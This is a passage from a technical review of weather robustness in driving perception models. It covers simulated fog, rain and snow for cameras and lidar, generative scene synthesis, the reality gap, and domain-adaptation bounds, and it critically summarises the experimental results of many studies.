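| Worst levels, with an extra network branch | 2.1% | 23.9% | 22.1% | 13.8% |

The extra branch processes the image as a set of frequencies, which helps with blur and noise. Choosing the worst levels clearly helped when effects were combined. For unseen effects, that choice gained only about one point over using every level, while the branch added almost five. The method also did better after 2,500 seconds of training than the others did after 25,000.

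The accuracy measure is loose. It averages the shares of predictions that fall within 1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75 degrees of the correct angle, so a network that was always wrong by 10 degrees would score 50%. The paper's summary reports gains of up to 87% for combined effects and 77% for unseen ones, but these are the best single results on one dataset, where the average gains were 62% and 33%.

Larger networks gained less. On another dataset, the method improved accuracy under single effects by 13.5% for a small steering network but only 5.2% for the much deeper ResNet-152, which was already more accurate. Current driving networks are even larger, so they may also gain less.

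### Detectors in simulated winter

A car must also find other road users, which is harder than giving a photograph one label because many of them are small and far away. Michaelis and colleagues applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, at all five severities, to three detection datasets and tested detectors trained on clean images. Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its clean-image score on PASCAL VOC, a set of fairly simple photographs, 50% on the more crowded scenes of COCO, and only 33% on the German street scenes of Cityscapes.

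Their remedy was style transfer, which repaints each training image with the colours and textures of a randomly chosen painting but keeps the outlines, so the bounding boxes remain correct. A detector can no longer rely on the texture of tyres or tarmac and has to use shapes. The researchers trained one Faster R-CNN on the original images, one on the repainted images only, and one on both.

They also tested realistic simulated fog on Cityscapes. For weather and darkness recorded on real roads, they used BDD100K and trained only on its clear or daytime images. All scores are mAP averaged over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%:

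| Test images | Original images | Painted images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clean | 36.4 | 28.5 | 36.3 |
| Cityscapes, 15 corruptions | 12.2 | 14.7 | 17.2 |
| Simulated fog, 600 m visibility | 30.2 | 26.2 | 32.2 |
| Simulated fog, 300 m visibility | 25.1 | 24.7 | 29.9 |
| Simulated fog, 150 m visibility | 18.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| BDD100K, clear | 27.8 | 20.9 | 27.7 |
| BDD100K, rain | 27.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 |
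| BDD100K, snow | 23.6 | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, day | 30.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.5 |

Training on both kinds of image barely lowered the detector's score in clean conditions, although it doubled the number of training images. In the densest simulated fog, it recovered 7.5 of the 17.7 points (42%) that the ordinary detector had lost, without any foggy images in training. Panwar's team recovered almost 90% of a similar loss by training directly on simulated fog, though with a different detector and different scenes. When engineers know which weather to expect, imitating it closely in the training images probably works better than altering the images in general ways.

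The gains on real roads were much smaller. Adding painted images recovered 0.6 of the 4.2 points lost in snow and 1.0 of the 8.5 points lost at night, about an eighth of the combined loss. Rain hardly lowered the scores, because many of the images tagged as rainy showed only wet roads.

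## Producing artificial bad weather with physics, simulators and generative models

Training a detector on close imitations of fog restored more of the performance it lost in fog than training it on general alterations did, but the test fog was also simulated, so the benefit may not carry over to real fog. Engineers imitate weather by computing its effects and applying them to real recordings, building whole scenes in a simulator, or having a generative model redraw a clear scene.

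### Computing fog from distance

Software can add fog to a photograph using Koschmieder's law, which gives each pixel's new colour from its original colour, the fog's density and brightness, and the distance to whatever the pixel shows. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool used this method in 2018 to make Foggy Cityscapes, a foggy copy of the Cityscapes street scenes. Later work often uses Foggy Cityscapes as a reference. Adding fog doesn't move anything in the picture, so the labels from the clear photograph still apply, except to objects that the fog hides completely.

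The hard part of adding fog to a photograph is finding the distance to everything in it. Lidar measures distance only at scattered points and over a limited range, so methods that fill in the gaps between those points often leave the sky and distant buildings clear. Clear2Fog, the software that Mohamed and Huang present in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, instead uses a network that estimates distance from the photograph alone. Clear2Fog takes the fog's brightness from parts of the image more than 1,000 m away, and it keeps the fog's colour neutral to avoid the blue or green tint that older methods produced.

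Mohamed and Huang showed 22 volunteers pairs of foggy images, one from Clear2Fog and one from an older dataset called Multifog KITTI, and the volunteers judged the Clear2Fog image more realistic in 93% of 440 choices. This realism didn't measurably improve detection. They pretrained detectors on each kind of fog, using the same distance estimates for both, and then trained them on real fog. The detector pretrained on Clear2Fog's images scored at most 27.2 mAP, the one pretrained on the older kind scored 27.9, and one with no artificial fog scored 25.5. The difference between the two kinds of fog is smaller than the variation between training runs, since the older fog's blue tint looks wrong to people but doesn't hide the outlines of cars.

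The main experiment used about 270,000 clear daytime images from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recordings from Waymo's cars. Mohamed and Huang trained one Faster R-CNN on the clear images, one on copies with a visibility of 150 m, and one on copies with visibilities from 50 to 300 m. The real fog came from 1,140 images in Seeing Through Fog, a dataset recorded in a different region. The scores are mAP:

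| Training images | Clear test | Simulated fog, 150 m | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 33.5 | 26.4 | 6.5 |
| Simulated fog, 150 m | 29.3 | 31.9 | 6.3 |
| Simulated fog, 50–300 m | 30.8 | 31.9 | 5.9 |

Training on simulated fog recovered more than three quarters of the performance lost in simulated fog, but none of the performance lost in real fog. It also lowered scores in clear weather by 3 to 4 points, so a developer would want to keep clear images in the training set. In three of four comparisons, training with mixed fog densities did about as well as training with one density while using three quarters as many images, but those tests all used simulated fog.

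The real-fog scores are so low that fog was probably not the main obstacle. A detector that Mohamed and Huang trained on only about 800 of the real foggy images scored 25.5 on held-out images from the same set. It learned about fog from those 800 images, but also about a new camera, new streets and perhaps different labelling habits. When a detector finds almost nothing in images from an unfamiliar camera, its scores are weak evidence of how well it copes with fog. The experiment shows that a large gain in simulated fog can disappear completely in a real test, but it doesn't prove that simulated fog is useless.

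### One detector for each density of fog

Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, tried matching the detector to the fog. They added four densities of fog to images from the Waymo Open Dataset, trained a separate YOLOv12m detector on each density and a fifth on the clear originals, and tested every detector in every condition. They trained on 8,100 images and tested on 4,800. Their densities correspond to visibilities of about 100, 50, 33 and 25 m. The table gives mAP50 for objects up to 100 m away:

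| Trained on | Clear | 100 m | 50 m | 33 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 42.4 | 33.8 | 25.5 | 18.8 | 14.1 |
| 100 m | 40.7 | 39.7 | 35.8 | 31.1 | 26.7 |
| 50 m | 37.7 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 32.7 | 29.3 |
| 33 m | 33.6 | 35.7 | 34.7 | 32.4 | 29.5 |
| 25 m | 26.8 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 28.2 | 26.5 |

In the densest fog, recall was 7.6% for the clear-trained detector and 23.2% for the detector trained in that fog, an improvement the paper emphasises. Two of the detectors trained in thinner fog did better there, with recalls of 24.2% and 25.4%. The detector trained in the densest fog had the lowest mAP50 of the four fog-trained detectors in every condition, including its own. This may be because its training images lacked information, since almost nothing remains of an object 50 m away when visibility is 25 m. If the training labels included objects as distant as those in the test labels, many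 training boxes contained only grey.

Chaar and Weidl suggest that cars should carry several specialised detectors instead of one general detector. They did not train a detector on all five conditions together, so they have no general detector to compare with. The detector trained only in the thinnest fog comes within three points of the best score in every column. A car with several detectors would also have to estimate the fog's density correctly to choose between them. All the fog in the test was simulated, so the result is weak evidence about real fog.

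### Rain streaks, puddles and drops on the lens

Rain is harder to imitate because it changes more of the picture. It darkens the sky, leaves drops on the lens and makes the road reflect headlights. *A-BDD* (2024) points out that an earlier simulator drew rain streaks one by one but left out the grey sky, wet surfaces, puddles and lens drops. *A-BDD* used 1,820 clear or overcast daytime images from BDD100K and made 35 altered versions of each by applying seven effects, including fog, glare, rain streaks, puddles and wet streets, at five strengths. The software used distance estimates to place reflections on the road. The altered images again kept the labels of the originals.

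They tested whether training on the images helped in real rain. A network trained on BDD100K to label every pixel had a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 61.4 on that dataset and 50.7 on rainy images from ACDC. mIoU measures overlap as for bounding boxes and averages it over the classes. The team then trained the network for 30 more rounds on each altered set separately. The best set, with fairly light rain streaks, raised the score on the rainy images to 52.1.

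That is a gain of 1.4 points against a gap of almost 11, and it may be overstated because the team picked the best of the 30 rounds by testing on the same rainy images used for the final score. Artificial sun glare from Albumentations, a free image-editing library, also raised the score in rain, to 51.1, so part of the gain probably came from the extra training and the choice of round. The comparison did not include retraining on the 1,820 unaltered images, which would have measured that part. The thickest artificial fog lowered the score to 49.3.

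The developers also looked for a way to predict which artificial images would help. Sets whose image features were closer to those of real rain, as measured by FID, tended to give better scores, with a correlation of −0.77. FID could help a team discard poor sets before spending money on training, but it is only a rough guide, because the best set was slightly further from real ACDC rain than the ordinary BDD100K training images. Images can also look like bad weather without helping a driving network. A network trained to recognise weather classed 99% of one artificial fog set as fog, yet none of the five fog sets gave the segmentation network a meaningful gain in rain.

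### Fog and snow in lidar scans

For lidar, the software changes points instead of pixels. The algorithm in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* takes a scan recorded in clear weather and a chosen fog density, then treats each point as follows:

1. It weakens the object's echo by the two-way loss in fog, exp(−2αR). At 30 m, with 50 m of visibility, 2.7% of the echo remains.
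2. It computes how much light the fog itself would send back from each distance along the beam, in steps of 10 cm, and finds the strongest value.
3. It leaves the point in place if the object's echo is still stronger, and otherwise moves it to the distance where the fog's echo peaks. A random factor between ½ and 2 then shifts it along the beam, since otherwise all the false points would form a neat circle around the car.

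As in real foggy scans, few false points appear where a beam soon meets a wall or a hillside, and many appear where it runs into open space. The 3D boxes around cars and people stay valid, although a box may contain no points. The method needs fitting to the sensor, so the researchers set the reflectivity of objects by comparing their results with real foggy scans. They also rescaled the intensities because the lidar adjusts its own sensitivity in a way its maker does not disclose.

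They trained five detectors on 3,469 clear scenes from Seeing Through Fog, either unchanged or with a random density of simulated fog, and tested them on 786 scenes of real dense fog. The table gives average precision for cars at medium difficulty:

| Detector | Clear-trained, clear test | Clear-trained, dense fog | Fog-trained, dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.1 | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| PointRCNN | 76.5 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
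| SECOND | 75.2 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| Part-A² | 73.8 | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| PointPillars | 74.6 | 35.2 | 39.1 |

Every detector improved, and their clear-weather scores changed by less than one point. This is better evidence than A-BDD's, because the researchers used only clear scenes to choose the final version of each detector, and the training and test data came from the same sensor. But the gains closed only 3% to 13% of the gap between clear weather and dense fog. Part of that gap comes from information that the fog destroyed, and part may come from differences between the scenes. For pedestrians, three detectors improved and two got slightly worse.

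Some of the same researchers extended the idea to snow in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022). Their software scatters virtual snowflakes around the sensor and calculates which beams each flake would block or reflect. It also simulates wet ground, since a wet road can reflect a pulse away from the car like a mirror and leave gaps in the scan. The paper reports that training with the simulated snow consistently improved several detectors on real snowy scenes, compared with clear-weather training, without making them worse in clear weather.

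### Distorting scans without a model of the weather

Each of these simulations covers one kind of weather. Li and colleagues use a more general method, which imitates the missing and misplaced points that bad weather causes. During training, it deletes between 20% and 80% of the points in a scan and shifts the rest by random amounts.

If heavy distortion removes most of a car's points and scatters the rest, what remains may look more like a bush, and training the network to call it a car may do harm. Li and colleagues therefore built a system that checks where the original label still fits. It first learns which mistakes the network typically makes on undistorted scans, such as confusing road with pavement. If the network's output for a distorted region follows one of the usual patterns for the labelled class, training uses the label as normal. Otherwise, the system discards the label there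 and trains the network to move its output towards the nearest usual pattern from any class.

They tested this on real scans from fog, rain and snow, where the network had to assign a class to every point. With no distortion in training, it scored 31.4 mIoU. Wide random distortion raised the score to 38.7, discarding bad labels raised it to 40.2, and the complete method raised it to 41.3. About three quarters of the gain came from random distortion. The score rose from 25.3 to 37.2 in snow and from 30.7 to 41.1 in dense fog. A network trained on real bad-weather scans scored 54.7, so the method closed a little over 40% of the gap without using any bad-weather data. The selective use of labels mattered more in clear weather, where random distortion alone lowered the score from 62.7 to 60.4, but the complete method scored 62.5.

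The score for cars rose from 67.1 to 88.3 and for cyclists from 8.3 to 24.0, but the score for people barely changed and the score for trucks fell from 38.5 to 29.0.

### Building the whole scene

A full simulator creates driving scenes without a recording. Engineers supply 3D models of streets, vehicles and people, rules for how traffic moves, a description of the weather, and a model of each sensor. The simulator then produces camera images and lidar scans with exact labels, even for a pedestrian hidden by fog, because the software placed every object. Unlike an edited recording, a simulation can also make other drivers slow down in the rain and tyres lose their grip, as long as somebody has programmed these effects.

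The images also contain only what somebody has built, which is how the roadside detector trained in a game engine came to depend on a single texture. Domain randomisation is meant to prevent this by changing textures, colours, lighting and camera positions at random, over a much wider range than in real life. One scene may have a purple road under a green sky. Like repainting photographs, this pushes the detector to rely on shape. If the variation is wide enough, a real street should look to the detector like one more variant.

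Domain randomisation is meant to make the training data varied enough to cover real-world conditions, but it can do this only along the dimensions that the engineers vary. A detector trained on a thousand random road colours won't learn about spray if the simulator never draws any. Too much variation can also remove useful clues, such as the red of a brake light.

The difference between simulated and real sensors can matter more than the weather. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained their network on synthetic scans of clear weather and tested it on the same real bad weather. It scored 15.5, about half the 31.4 scored by the network trained on undistorted real scans of clear weather. Their complete method raised the score to 27.2, still below that of the network trained on real scans.

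### Redrawing a scene with a generative model

A generative model can turn a clear image into a snowy one without an equation for snow. Engineers give it a photograph and either a text request or a collection of snowy examples, and it produces a new picture with the grey light, white verges and wet tarmac it has learned to associate with snow. The old labels stay correct only if every pedestrian and car remains in place, so somebody has to check. Generative models also offer less control than the fog equation, in which one number sets the visibility. In *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations*, Hammam, Sreedhar and colleagues (2024) say that details such as the size of raindrops or the shine of a wet street are difficult to control.

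Driving world models generate how a scene continues as the car moves through it. In principle, a driving system can steer inside the generated scene, and the scene changes in response. Waymo uses such a model to simulate camera and lidar data from text prompts. Nvidia's Cosmos family of world models can turn plain simulator output into realistic video in various conditions. These models learn how the world behaves from recordings, so they are likely to be least accurate for events that are rarely filmed, such as a skid on black ice. A generated video of a skid could look convincing but show the car stopping in the wrong place.

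### FrozenDrive at night and in rain

Generators also tend to reproduce the weather in their training data. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, learned to generate snow from internet pictures, but it can lose part of this ability when developers train it further on driving recordings with no snow. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *FrozenDrive* by leaving Stable Diffusion's parameters unchanged. They trained a separate network to guide it with a road map, 3D boxes around all the objects, distances and the car's movement, while a text prompt sets the weather. The generator processes all the camera views together and refers back to the previous frame so that the images from different cameras agree.

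They then trained SparseDrive, a network that detects objects and plans a path, on nuScenes recordings made in normal weather. In some versions, they replaced a share of the images with artificial night or rain scenes. They tested the network on real nuScenes recordings made at night or in rain. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over three seconds.

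| Source of artificial images | Detection at night (mAP) | Path error at night | Detection in rain (mAP) | Path error in rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 1.40 m | 31.6 | 0.75 m |
| Hand-written filters | 7.4 | 1.24 m | 30.8 | 0.76 m |
| DriveArena | 8.9 | 1.09 m | 33.5 | 0.71 m |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 12.7 | 1.11 m | 33.9 | 0.73 m |
| FrozenDrive | 18.2 | 0.93 m | 35.2 | 0.58 m |

These are large gains in real conditions, especially at night, but they don't show that a company can do without real night recordings. The generator was trained on nuScenes, which includes real night and rain scenes from the same cameras, while the basic version of SparseDrive was trained only on normal weather. FrozenDrive may have passed on some of what those real scenes contained to SparseDrive. Training SparseDrive directly on the real night and rain scenes would show how much the generator added, but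 Jeong and colleagues do not report that comparison. The path errors also come from an open-loop test, so they are only partial evidence of safe driving.

Snow was a harder test for the generator because nuScenes has none, but the evidence on snow is much weaker. Jeong and colleagues used CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a text. FrozenDrive's pictures scored 0.251 for snow, clearly higher than DriveArena's 0.228. Real snowy images scored 0.271 and normal-weather images 0.195. But for rain and night, all three generators scored higher than real photographs, which suggests that CLIP gives higher scores to pictures that match a stereotype of the weather. The paper reports no test of whether artificial snow helps a car detect anything in real snow.

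Another of its experiments shows how many labels may be wrong. The researchers recreated nuScenes scenes in their original conditions and ran an existing driving network, UniAD, on the copies. UniAD scored 38.0 mAP on the real images and 21.9 on FrozenDrive's, which was the best result of any generator in the comparison. For bicycles, the score fell from about 36 to 9. Some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar look of the images, but in many cases the generator probably drew the object badly or left it out. Training on such images encourages false alarms, just as training with boxes around objects hidden by fog does.

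### What artificial weather leaves out

Researchers call the difference between artificial and real data the reality gap. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) traces it to differences in object appearance, environment, sensors, background and scene composition. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) also includes differences in behaviour, which matter as much as appearance when a car has to plan.

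A sunny photograph with computed fog shows several of these differences. The shadows are still sharp, although real fog softens them, and Mohamed and Huang list removing them as future work. Street lamps have no halo, and A-BDD reports the same omission in Foggy Cityscapes. Most cars have their headlights off. The street is as busy as on any fine day, whereas real fog usually keeps some drivers and pedestrians at home. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of drone detection, found a similar problem with rain. Streaks painted over an image ignore the scene's shape and lighting, so they often stand out as artefacts that a network could learn to recognise.

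Spray is particularly difficult because it depends on how vehicles move. A lorry on a wet motorway throws up a cloud that grows with its speed and can hide the car behind it. If software edits each frame separately, nothing makes the cloud follow the lorry from one frame to the next. A driver behind the lorry would also drop back in real spray, but an edited recording keeps the distance and speed from the original drive in clear, dry weather.

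The same gap affects testing. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) warns that a system's behaviour in artificial conditions doesn't necessarily predict its behaviour in real ones, and argues that developers have to assess realism case by case. If a company trains and tests a detector with the same fog software, the detector can pass by learning patterns specific to its artificial fog.

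### Mixing artificial and real data

The best results come from combining artificial and real data. *WorkIng* (2026) tested this with motorway roadworks. Driving models trained only in the simulator CARLA missed the human driver's path on real roads by 7 to 9 m, and their planned paths led to collisions in 5.5% to 7% of cases. Adding the same kind of simulated data to real recordings reduced path errors by 7% to 15% and collisions by 18% to 45% compared with training on real recordings alone. Both models tested improved, by day and by night. For example, UniAD-Tiny's daytime collision rate fell from 2.14% to 1.17%. The simulated scenes probably helped by supplying dangerous situations that the real recordings lacked.

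*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) used artificial data to prepare detectors for a new area. The researchers rebuilt the area's streets in a simulator and used a generative model to make the images realistic. The detector DETR3D scored 40.0 mAP in the target area after training on real data from elsewhere, and 45.5 after training on artificial data alone. Training on both raised its score to 51.0, compared with 48.8 for real data from the target area. A second detector, PETR, also scored higher with the combined data than with real data from the target area, but only by 55.8 to 55.2. The combined data came from more sources, which may explain its advantage. Copying the target streets was also essential, since DETR3D scored only 29.4 with other artificial data.

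Neither experiment involved weather, which may benefit less because a blizzard, unlike a street, has no fixed shape to copy. Mohamed and Huang's fog experiment supports this concern. They pretrained detectors on artificial fog, then trained them further on real foggy images. With the usual settings, pretraining lowered the score from 25.5 to between 23.6 and 24.9. When they made each training step ten times larger, the pretrained detectors scored between 25.7 and 26.7. They chose that step size by trying several on the test images and did not report a similar search for the detector trained only on real fog, so the true gain may be smaller. The best score, 26.7, came from pretraining on the older Multifog KITTI, which has fewer than 7,500 images. Pretraining on Clear2Fog's 270,000 images added at most 0.6 points to the score from training only on about 800 photographs of real fog.

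## How far robustness extends beyond the conditions trained on

Recordings, altered images and artificial images cover only the conditions that somebody captured or thought to imitate. A car will eventually encounter others, such as hail, or fog thicker than any in its training data. Whether its model still works then depends partly on factors that more data of the same kind would not change.

### What the training data leave open

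Suppose that visibility is at least 100 m in every image the training source can produce. One pedestrian detector, f, works reasonably well in all fog. Another, g, gives the same output as f when visibility is 100 m or more, but reports an empty road when visibility is lower. The two detectors have the same loss on every training image and the same expected loss over the training distribution, R_P(f) = R_P(g). Even a million more images from the same source would not show which is better. In fog with 50 m of visibility, which is outside the support of the training distribution, f still finds pedestrians but g misses them all.

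Ordinary training can produce less extreme versions of g. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method that trains several models to do about equally well on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. The more such models exist, the less the training data determine how a model will behave on unfamiliar data, and the paper argues that all but the simplest tasks leave this behavior partly undetermined. It also warns that a model can do well in new conditions by accident. One good result in hail would therefore be weak evidence that the next version of the same network will also do well in hail.

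How a model behaves in conditions absent from its training data depends on more than the data. The network's design, its pretraining and the training procedure all favour some solutions over others, and they can favour the right one. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) proves that a model can be guaranteed to classify some new examples correctly even where the training data have zero density. The proof assumes that the examples of each class are connected, that different classes stay apart, and that the model's internal features change gradually with the input.

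Pictures of a car in slowly thickening fog form a connected chain, each slightly different from the last. As long as they stay clearly different from pictures of an empty road, a model can carry the label "car" over from thin fog to thicker fog. In the thickest fog, pictures with and without a car look the same, so the assumption that they stay distinct fails. Clear images alone don't show how thick the fog must be for this to happen.

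### Straight lines outside the training range

A simple task with a known answer makes the problem easier to measure. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) trained small transformers to predict y for a new x, given some points on a line y = a + bx. Two points determine a line, so least squares, the standard method for fitting lines, solves the task exactly for any a and b.

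Naim and colleagues trained four networks, drawing a, b and x from a different range for each. They then tested all four with x between −1 and 1 and with increasingly wide ranges for a and b. The table shows the mean squared error:

| Training range | Test ±1 | Test ±2 | Test ±3 | Test ±5 | Test ±7 | Test ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |
| ±5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.61 |
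| ±10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| ±100 | 2,218 | 2,374 | 2,494 | 2,472 | 2,318 | 2,093 |

These errors can be compared with the error of a network that always answers zero, which equals the mean square of the correct answer. For a test range of ±σ, that is σ²/3 + σ²/9 = 4σ²/9, or 0.44 at ±1 and 44 at ±10. The network trained on ±1 is nearly perfect in its own range, but at ±10 its error is more than half that of always answering zero.

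With the training range widened to ±5, the network fails only at larger values. Its error stays at or below 0.03 up to ±5 and then grows more than fiftyfold by ±10. But the wider ranges also made the networks less precise on easy cases. At ±1, the network trained on ±10 has an error of 0.13, almost a third of the error from always outputting zero. Training detectors on simulated fog similarly lowered their scores in clear weather.

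The network trained on ±100 fails every test in the table, even though all of them lie inside its training range. Training on the average loss probably explains much of this. With b and x both as large as 100, the mean squared answer in training is about 11 million, so an error of 2,200 is only 0.02% of it. Reducing such an error would barely lower the average loss, just as fixing the snowy frames would barely lower an average over mostly dry ones. Naim and colleagues don't treat this row as evidence about extrapolation, because the answers are so much larger than in the other rows.

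Least squares works at every scale because it assumes that the answer is a straight line. The transformers evidently learned something narrower. Their outputs level off at fixed values as the correct answers grow, partly because a final normalising step limits how large the outputs can be. But a network trained without that step had an even higher error at ±10, of 36. These are small networks on an artificial task, so the results don't show how quickly a driving system fails. They do show that a model with near-perfect results inside a range can do very poorly just outside it.

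### A limit on the error in new conditions

Learning theory can still put an upper limit on the error in new conditions if something is known about how they differ from the old ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind. For a classifier h that answers yes or no, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian,

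ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_old(h) is its error rate in the old conditions, such as clear weather, and ε_new(h) is its error rate in the new ones, such as rain. The distance d measures how differently the available classifiers can behave in the two conditions:

d = 2 · max over h, h′ of |P_old(h ≠ h′) − P_new(h ≠ h′)|

P(h ≠ h′) is the share of images on which two classifiers disagree. If some pair disagrees on 5% of clear images and 15% of rainy ones, and no other pair shows a larger change, then ½d is 10%. The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best single classifier for both conditions:

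λ = min over h of [ε_old(h) + ε_new(h)]

If that classifier, h*, misclassifies 1% of clear images and 4% of rainy ones, λ is 5%. A classifier with 2% error in clear weather then has at most 2% + 10% + 5% = 17% error in rain.

The proof takes three steps:

1. In rain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_new(h) ≤ ε_new(h*) + P_new(h ≠ h*).
2. By the definition of d, the two disagree in rain at most ½d more often than in clear weather.
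3. In clear weather, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so P_old(h ≠ h*) ≤ ε_old(h) + ε_old(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound.

This formula applies directly to the two fog detectors. If two classifiers agree on every clear image and disagree on every snowy one, ½d is 100%, and the bound allows any error rate. Large networks are probably flexible enough to represent such pairs.

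Engineers can estimate a distance of this kind without labels. They train a classifier to tell images from the two conditions apart and add up its two error rates. If it misclassifies 10% of clear images as foggy and 10% of foggy images as clear, the distance is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6. If it does no better than chance, the error rates add up to 1 and the distance is zero. The distance in the bound is usually larger because it requires a more flexible classifier, one that can mark any region where two models disagree.

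Snow is easy to tell from clear weather, so the distance d is probably close to 2, its largest possible value. But the five detectors trained on clear images lost only 16% to 24% of their scores on real snow. The bound describes the worst of all the classifiers a network could represent, and ordinary training usually finds a much better one than that. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) adds that the bound covers only yes-or-no classification and that the maximization in d can be hard to compute. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding what can go wrong than for certifying a car.

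The term λ covers failures that no training on the old conditions can prevent. It is large when the same input needs different answers in the old and new conditions. For example, a planner that receives only boxes and lane lines can get the same input on ice as on dry road, but it has to slow down on ice. λ is also large when fog makes a road with a pedestrian look the same as one without. Measuring λ requires labels from the new conditions, which the engineers may not have.

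Some methods adapt a model to fog by making its internal features for foggy images resemble those for clear ones. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* points out that the features can match perfectly while the classes are swapped. Foggy buses might get the features of clear lorries, and foggy lorries those of clear buses. The model would then mislabel nearly every foggy bus, even though its error on clear images and the measured distance between foggy and clear features were both low.

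Adding examples from the new conditions reduces the distance, but only slowly. If a share w of the training data comes from snow, the distance between the training data and snow is multiplied by 1 − w, so with 2% snow, 98% of it remains. Ben-David and colleagues also studied giving the new examples a total weight of α in the training loss. The weighted error then differs from the error in the new conditions by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), so giving the snowy frames half of the weight halves that limit. With only a few snowy frames, however, a large weight makes the result depend heavily on which frames were collected. The best weight depends on how many examples there are of each kind and how far apart the conditions are.

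### From one kind of noise to another

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested networks outside their training conditions by comparing them with people on distorted photographs. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The researchers collected 82,880 answers across twelve kinds of distortion.

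Networks trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people when the colours changed, but worse when the images were noisy, blurred or rotated. They also made odd mistakes, such as one network labelling almost every image as a bottle under strong noise.

The researchers then trained networks on distorted images. These networks beat people on the distortion they were trained on but did very badly on others. The clearest case was a ResNet-50 trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns some pixels black or white and leaves the rest unchanged. It did no better than chance on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, even though the two kinds of noise look similar to a person.

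A possible explanation is that each kind of noise is best removed by a different method. Suppose nine neighbouring pixels should all have a brightness of 100, and salt-and-pepper noise sets one of them to 0 and another to 255. A network can ignore the two extremes and take the correct value from the others. With uniform noise, every pixel is slightly wrong, so averaging them works better. A network trained on only one kind of noise may not learn the other method.

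Geirhos and colleagues showed that a network's robustness to one visual disturbance doesn't automatically extend to another, even when the two look similar to a person. In their example, people at a carnival recognise one another through a shower of confetti even if they have never seen one before, and a self-driving car should also recognise people through confetti without training on it. Their networks were small by current standards and learned from about a fifth of ImageNet, so the result is a poor estimate of how current models would do.

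### Measuring how similar two alterations are

Methods such as AugMix and DeepAugment train models on many alterations that exclude the corruptions in ImageNet-C, yet the models still do well on that test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked whether the models were robust in general or the training alterations resembled the test corruptions. For example, AugMix can overlay several shifted copies of a picture, which looks much like motion blur. In their first experiment, training with geometric operations such as shifting greatly reduced errors on motion blur, while training with colour changes didn't help.

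To measure the resemblance, they passed images through a network trained on ordinary pictures and recorded its last layer of features before and after an alteration. The average change describes the alteration:

f(t) = average over images x of [features(t(x)) − features(x)]

The Minimal Sample Distance (MSD) is the distance from a corruption to the closest of many sampled training alterations:

MSD = min over a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

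Here a is a training alteration and c is a sample of the corruption. Suppose the features are just two numbers, with the corruption at (3, 0) and three training alterations at (0, 0), (1, 4) and (3, 1). The closest alteration is 1 away from the corruption, so the MSD is 1, although the average of the three alterations is about 2.4 away.

Mintun and colleagues measured the distance from the test to the closest training alteration, rather than to the average one, because networks can learn from rare examples. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between the average training alteration and the test grew steadily, but the error stayed low until almost no impulse noise was left. In this respect networks do much better than the Ben-David bound suggests, since a small share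 of the right examples can be enough.

They then trained networks on small photographs using each of the 512 combinations of nine simple operations. A lower MSD generally went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. The relationship was weak for brightness. For fog, MSD failed to predict the errors of AutoAugment, a method that searches for good combinations of operations, so MSD would need further testing before anyone used it to choose training data for weather.

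If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that don't resemble those in ImageNet-C. The researchers designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like the old ones, including sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. They set the strengths so that a network with standard training made about as many errors on the new set as on the old. The table shows the error rates of a ResNet-50 and the improvement over standard training:

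| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new set | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| Noise in square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Painted images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

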